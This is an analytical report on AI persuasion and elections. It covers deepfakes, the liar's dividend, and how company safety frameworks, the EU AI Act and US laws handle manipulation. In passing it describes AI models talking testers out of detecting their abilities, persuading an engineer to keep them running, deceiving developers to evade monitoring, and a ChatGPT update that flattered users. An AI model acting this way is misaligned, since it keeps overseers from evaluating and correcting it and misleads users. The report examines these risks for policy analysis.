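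Few outsiders could exploit this, but the company that owns the assistant could. The sceptical argument therefore applies better to outsiders trying to flood the internet than to whoever controls a widely used product. Chen, Kalla and Le worry about malicious actors gaining such control, although their experiments cover only single conversations.

Another reply to the sceptics is that a small effect can decide a close race. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. In a state with 5 million adults, the advertised chatbot would gain about 1,100 supporters for the tuition policy, enough to decide a referendum that close. For a presidential candidate, the earlier estimate of 6,000 votes nationwide comes to only about 115 in a state that size.

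A campaign also cannot predict which race will come down to 500 votes. When one does, the weather or a confusing ballot paper might also have changed the result. The AI's contribution can still be harmful, but it is hard to prove and unattractive for a campaign to plan around.

Deceiving people about the voting process could be more efficient than changing their opinions. The New Hampshire calls could work without a long conversation or a change in anyone's political views. If, hypothetically, 3% of 20,000 recipients had stayed home because of the calls, 600 votes would have been lost. The low average effect of political persuasion is therefore little reassurance about this kind of fraud.

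### When real evidence looks fake

AI can also do harm by making people doubt things that are true. In 2024, social media users claimed that photographs of the crowd at a Kamala Harris campaign event were fake because the side of her plane did not reflect the crowd. Thousands of people had been there, and journalists had taken their own photographs. The crowd was missing from the reflection because the plane was angled away from it (Atlantic Council, 2024).

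The liar's dividend is the benefit people get from claiming that real evidence against them is fake. Suppose a mayor would lose 30 of every 100 supporters if they all believed a genuine recording of her accepting a bribe. If a third of those 30 accept her claim that AI made the recording, she loses only 20. For this to work, her supporters must have heard that such fakes exist, but she doesn't have to make one or know anything about AI.

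Simon and colleagues argue that this tactic does not depend on AI. Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape, in which he boasted about groping women, years before convincing voice-cloning tools were widely available. They accept that limited evidence suggests the tactic can help politicians, but they think its success depends mainly on partisanship and on how far people already trust the person making the denial. That seems right about committed supporters but less convincing about someone with no strong loyalty, who might have dismissed the excuse in 2005, before seeing a perfect deepfake of a celebrity.

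General doubt can spread even if few people see a political deepfake, because news coverage can make a rare fake famous and also encourages suspicion. The legal scholar Nathaniel Persily argued, in remarks reported by Harvard's Ash Center, that "AI panic is itself a democracy problem". He worried more about people losing trust in authentic material than about the deepfakes, which he considered very rare.

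When fakes are rare, suspicion can cause more mistakes than it prevents. Suppose 2 of the 100 political videos someone watches are fake. A person who believes all of them makes 2 mistakes, while a suspicious person who spots both fakes but also rejects 15 genuine videos makes 15. Suspicion could still be worthwhile if the fakes were about something vital, but as a general habit it leaves this person worse informed.

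Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, fears that some voters will decide to believe nothing, which would make it hard to vote based on facts. The political scientist Ernesto Calvo predicted in The Texas Tribune (2026) that AI images and videos would eventually make voters care less about accuracy. Both are plausible but remain predictions. Trust in politicians and the news also falls for other reasons, such as real scandals, so a decline during an election with many deepfakes would not show that AI had caused it.

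*Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, that tested whether warnings do more good than harm. A misleading article written by AI influenced people's reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to AI. Warning people beforehand about AI as a source reduced their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Adding a disclaimer did not help either.

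These people became more distrustful but not much harder to mislead. The experiments measured trust in AI-generated information, not in news generally, so they do not show that warnings damage journalism. But an election authority that keeps warning voters about AI could make it easier for the bribe-taking mayor to deny a real recording, while doing little to protect them from fake ones.

Correcting the article's specific claims afterwards worked much better, and combining the correction with the earlier warning removed the article's influence entirely. However, everyone in the experiment who was meant to receive a correction did, whereas in an election many people who see a fake may never see the fact-check.

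Rival campaigns' chatbots may largely cancel out each other's effect on voters, but fake recordings from both sides add to the same doubt. If each campaign releases a fake recording of the other's candidate, voters have two reasons to distrust the next recording, including a real one.

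## Where company safety frameworks and laws place the risk

Developers and lawmakers had to decide how to treat AI persuasion while the evidence was still emerging, and they reached very different answers. The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they look for in a new model and what they will do if they find one. The frameworks deal mainly with weapons, hacking and loss of human control. OpenAI included persuasion in its first framework, dropped it in 2025, and brought it back under another name in a separate document in 2026. Google added a threshold for manipulation between OpenAI's last two changes. EU law bans some manipulation outright, while California's law on the most capable models counts deaths, injuries and property damage, which dishonest election campaigns rarely cause.

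### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed persuasion as one of four tracked categories of catastrophic risk, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a long one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast. A model could produce persuasive content up to its own level of skill with almost no human effort. The framework's risk levels therefore compare the model's output with kinds of human persuasion.

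| Level | What the model can match | What OpenAI expected to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Typical human content, such as a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a random person | Cheap help for biased journalism, voter turnout campaigns and scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections |
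| Critical | Content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI would release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing one that still scored Critical. It also planned to test versions without safeguards, including some fine-tuned for misuse, to see the worst an attacker could get from them.

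Current models have clearly reached OpenAI's Medium level, since chatbots now match or beat short campaign videos in experiments. What would count as High is much harder to say, because a country-wide change agent has an audience as well as skill at arguing, and laboratory conversations measure only the skill. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that its levels were speculative.

### Why OpenAI took persuasion out

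OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, dropped the category. OpenAI now tracked a capability only if the risk it created met five criteria:

- plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm
- measurable: tests can follow the capability closely
- severe: the harm could reach a set scale
- net new: people could not already cause it, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021
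- instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is felt at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not go through them one by one. Its explanation points most directly to severity, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under this definition, damage to democracy counts only through the casualties or economic losses it causes. A stolen presidential election would not qualify by itself, but it could if it led to a war that the rightful winner would have avoided.

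OpenAI also left persuasion out of its "research categories", a second list it created for capabilities that don't meet the criteria for the first but might still contribute to severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to that second list.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three replacements: the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave; limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse, which produce the reports on influence operations. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It pointed to its work on C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, and its support for state laws on the origin of AI content.

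### The argument over the removal

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), a Fortune article, reports reactions to the company's downgrading of persuasion as a risk. Oren Etzioni, whose organisation TrueMedia offers tools for fighting AI-manipulated content, thought the downgrade was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, objected that it ignored context, because persuasion could be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a wider pattern of companies dropping a risk from their rules just as their systems approach it.

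An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI found the change reasonable. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a more ambiguous danger than a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. He added that terms of service could deal with malicious uses.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, contains the fullest argument against the removal. Its writer could find only one technical ground for it, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which Meta had proposed first. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed its criteria. The writer accepts the idea behind the requirement, that people can cope with a harm if they can respond after it starts, but argues that a sufficiently persuasive model could talk them out of responding. A model at the Critical level could presumably also convince its testers that it had not reached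 that level.

That argument concerns models far more persuasive than any that researchers have tested. The opinion shifts in today's experiments fade considerably within a month on their own. Still, preparedness frameworks are meant to plan for abilities that models do not have yet, and an election result can be permanent even if the opinions behind it last only a few weeks.

OpenAI has the better argument on covert campaigns, because monitoring can reveal them and tests before release cannot. Its argument is weaker when the model misleads its own user, as with the update OpenAI released later that month that made ChatGPT flatter people. An investigation of misuse would not have caught that problem. A test for persuasion might also have missed it, since agreeing with someone is different from changing their mind, but a broader test for manipulation could have caught it.

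### The return as "harmful manipulation"

OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. The framework covers cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as risks from the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

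Harmful manipulation has no tiers, while the other three categories each have three, with examples of what a model at each tier can do. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for those three, but says its approach to assessing harmful manipulation is exploratory and at an early stage. It thinks that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than evaluating models beforehand.

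OpenAI promises not to release any model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. But it has no risk tiers for manipulation, so it has not defined in advance which test results would be unacceptable. If an OpenAI engineer found that a new model was twice as manipulative as the last one, they could report it but could not point to a threshold that required the company to act.

The two frameworks also have different aims. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that document still does not cover persuasion. The newer framework applies parts of that approach to specific legal requirements. It includes harmful manipulation, most likely because the EU's code of practice names that risk.

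OpenAI may revise its existing safety framework. After its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and another model, Astra, showed signs of critical hacking ability, the company said in August that it would extend its approach (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite. The planned changes concern security, monitoring and alignment, and the announcement does not mention persuasion. In September, OpenAI was still using the existing framework to classify Astra, according to its *Path to Astra*.

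### Google's threshold

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. Google uses this term for a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), presented the new level as a way of putting Google DeepMind's research on the mechanisms of manipulation into practice.

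Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps the threshold and labels it exploratory. A model reaches it only if all of these conditions hold:

- it has manipulative capabilities that can change beliefs and behaviour
- the changes are systematic and substantial
- they happen in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified
- they happen over the course of interactions with the model
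- the result could reasonably be additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI

The condition about behaviour matters because changes in opinion often fail to predict what people do. Google DeepMind's human trials measured both, which gives Google some evidence for the first part of the test. The last part needs a separate estimate of how many people the model would reach and what they would do next, which survey experiments cannot provide. Google does not define "severe" by a number of deaths or dollars. This gives it more room than OpenAI to count political damage, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a model has reached the threshold.

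The condition about interactions narrows the threshold considerably. A chatbot that talks savers into a fraudulent investment could meet it, but the invented consultant's fake newspaper probably could not, because its readers never interact with the model that wrote the stories.

Google places the threshold under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm. Before publicly releasing a model that reached the threshold, Google would have to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its precautions had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. As part of that argument, Google may conclude that releasing its model adds little risk if a comparable rival model with weaker safeguards is already available.

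Google does not require that review for use inside the company. This makes sense if the danger is an outside propagandist, but it does not cover a model that persuades an engineer to leave it running. Google addresses that case under misalignment, where a lower "tracked" level covers models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation to undermine human control. Manipulation has no tracked level, so a manipulative model below the severe threshold falls under Google's general safety practices, although Google says it may add tracked levels for more risks.

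The threshold also determines how well Google should protect the model's weights from theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards. For manipulation, Google recommends "Security level 2+", which builds on a scale from the research organisation RAND and is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Possible measures include background checks, round-the-clock incident response and simulated attacks. Google recommends the same level for models that could help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research.

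Google does not call for stricter security for manipulation because it thinks the harm would come more slowly than in other scenarios and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. It therefore sees little justification for security measures that would slow its research.

Both reasons have some merit. A pathogen can spread before anyone identifies it, while a propaganda campaign usually needs weeks and leaves public traces. But the slower pace helps only if somebody notices the harm, and small shifts in opinion are hard to detect. Social defences have a similar weakness. The one that worked best in experiments was correcting a specific false article, which requires someone to find the falsehood first.

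### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Few companies had thresholds for persuasion when OpenAI removed its own. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* had praised the first version of OpenAI's framework for including persuasion, a risk that similar frameworks at other companies left out.

The main frameworks that three other developers used in 2025 fit that description. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons and for models that could automate AI research. Meta's Frontier AI Framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's Risk Management Framework came a little closer. Under loss of control, it required that a model lie less than half the time when a test put it under pressure. That limit is generous, and the test measures honesty rather than influence.

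A company can act on the problem without setting a threshold for it. Anthropic banned the operators of the French news network and the Central African radio campaign under its ordinary usage rules. Such rules take effect after a customer has acted, whereas a threshold can delay a model's release.

### What the EU prohibits

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than any of these companies' frameworks because Article 5 bans AI systems that manipulate people in certain ways, however capable the model is. The ban has applied since February 2025 and covers anyone who sells, supplies or uses such a system in the EU. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

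The first part of the ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second part applies similar conditions about distortion and harm to systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

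Regulators can therefore act before anyone is hurt, but they must show that significant harm was at least reasonably likely, because process harm alone does not trigger Article 5. If the chatbot that plays on a man's fear of heart disease to sell him a supplement also encourages him to stop taking his prescribed medicine, serious harm is likely and the ban could apply before he falls ill. If he only wastes €10, the ban probably does not apply.

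Political persuasion is hard to fit under the Act because it is far from obvious that voting for a different candidate counts as significant harm to the voter or anyone else, even if the voter was deceived. Unplanned manipulation is also hard to fit under the Act. The Act covers a distorting effect as well as a distorting aim, but because it includes the word "purposefully", the developer of a sycophantic chatbot could argue that it never designed the technique.

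The Act deals with elections more directly in its list of high-risk systems, which includes AI intended to influence the outcome of a vote or how people vote. Tools that only help a campaign organise itself are exempt if voters do not see their output. High-risk systems are permitted, subject to duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were set to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

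### The code of practice and the labels

The AI Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including assessing and reducing "systemic risks". A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Goldman and Kahn reported that, while the code was still a draft, some members of the European Parliament complained that it had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

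The final code made harmful manipulation one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. Its definition is wider than OpenAI's because it covers the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, and mentions the targeting of high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations. A model that persuaded one official or one engineer could therefore meet the definition.

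Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still meet the AI Act's requirements, but can choose how. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026, so regulators have had little time to decide whether a category without tiers, like OpenAI's, is enough.

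Article 50 of the Act instead requires disclosure. Companies must design chatbots so that users know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it, with lighter rules for satire and art. Publishers must disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

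As passed, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would give generators already on the market until 2 February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks, so their deadline depends on the proposal's outcome.

A duty to label AI-generated content works best on people who already follow rules. The operator of a fake news site is unlikely to add a label, and can use a private model that does not mark its output. Labels may also do little when they are present, since disclaimers did not reduce the influence of a misleading AI-generated article in experiments. The duty could still help platforms and reporters identify content from mainstream tools. Breaches are also simple for regulators to prove, because they need to show only that the label was missing and do not have to measure anyone's beliefs.

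### California counts deaths and dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

This law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a model that evades the control of its developer or user, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

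Persuasion is not among the listed kinds of conduct. If a chatbot convinced 60 people in different towns to give up their cancer treatment over the course of a year and all of them died, the deaths would exceed the threshold of 50. But they would not have come from a single incident, and giving bad medical advice is not listed. A stolen election would have the same problem and would also fall short of the numerical threshold.

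The law barely addresses models that mislead voters, but it does cover one kind of deception. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get round their controls or monitoring if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the California numbers only as an example of severe harm, so it can include manipulation without claiming that an influence operation would kill 50 people.

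### Election deepfakes in the states and the courts

More than half of US states, including California, had separate laws on political deepfakes by the end of 2025. Some require a label, and others ban certain deceptive content for a period before an election. Texas's 2019 law, an early example, makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. A video released in September before a November election falls outside that window, although people can keep sharing it until they vote.

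The main obstacle is the First Amendment, which strongly protects political speech, including much false speech. In 2024 California banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content during the 120 days before a vote. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025. He thought the state could protect elections in ways that restricted less speech, and that false speech should usually be answered with more speech.

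The same judge also rejected a California law that required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, based on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Together, the rulings left California with little power over the people who make such videos or the companies that spread them.

Courts have not settled the question for other states. In January 2025 a federal judge declined, for procedural reasons, to block Minnesota's ban and did not decide whether it was constitutional. Kohls, who had also sued there, faced little risk under the law because he labelled his videos as parody, and the other challenger had waited too long.

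Narrower laws are more likely to survive a court challenge. A ban on lies about when and where to vote restricts much less political argument than a ban on deceptive portrayals of candidates. Older rules can sometimes cover such lies too. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone networks, fined the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls that imitated Biden $6 million for breaking caller ID rules. However, a state jury acquitted him in 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

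### What each instrument leaves out

| Instrument | What triggers action | Who must act | When | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | A tracked capability reaches a "High" or "Critical" level | OpenAI | Before release, or during development | All persuasion, which OpenAI handles through usage rules and monitoring |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | For manipulation, mainly signs of misuse, with no set level | OpenAI | Mostly after release | Other companies' models, and manipulation that monitoring misses |
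| Google's Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Substantial changes in belief and behaviour that could cause severe harm | Google | Before public release | Published articles and posts, and harm below the severe scale |
| AI Act, Article 5 | A banned technique that distorts a decision and makes significant harm likely | Anyone supplying or using the system | Since February 2025 | Manipulation without likely significant harm, and perhaps most political persuasion |
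| EU code of practice | A model poses a systemic risk | Developers that have signed | Before release and throughout the model's use | Smaller models, and private copies once someone has downloaded them |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Someone uses a chatbot, synthetic content or a deepfake | Developers and users, depending on the duty | From August 2026 as passed | Operators who ignore the rule, and slanted answers from a labelled chatbot |
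| California's frontier law | A listed incident could cause over 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in losses | Large developers | Since January 2026 | Nearly all influence on opinions and elections |
| State deepfake laws | A deceptive imitation, often close to an election | Whoever makes or spreads it | Usually a set period before the vote | Persuasive text, chatbots, and content that courts protect |

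In practice, most of these instruments do not reach anonymous campaigns that run on downloaded models. Article 5 or a state law might forbid what the operators do, but a regulator would first have to find them, and they may be in another country.

When a company slants its own assistant, the problem is different because everyone knows who owns it. Suppose a company instructs its chatbot to describe one party's tax plan a little more favourably than the other's. The company's usage rules bind only its customers. Users already know they are talking to AI, no deepfake is involved, and the slant is unlikely to cause the kind of harm that Article 5 requires. The EU code comes closest to covering this case, since it addresses the strategic distortion of beliefs across large populations, but the company that wrote the instruction would be the first to assess whether its chatbot does this.
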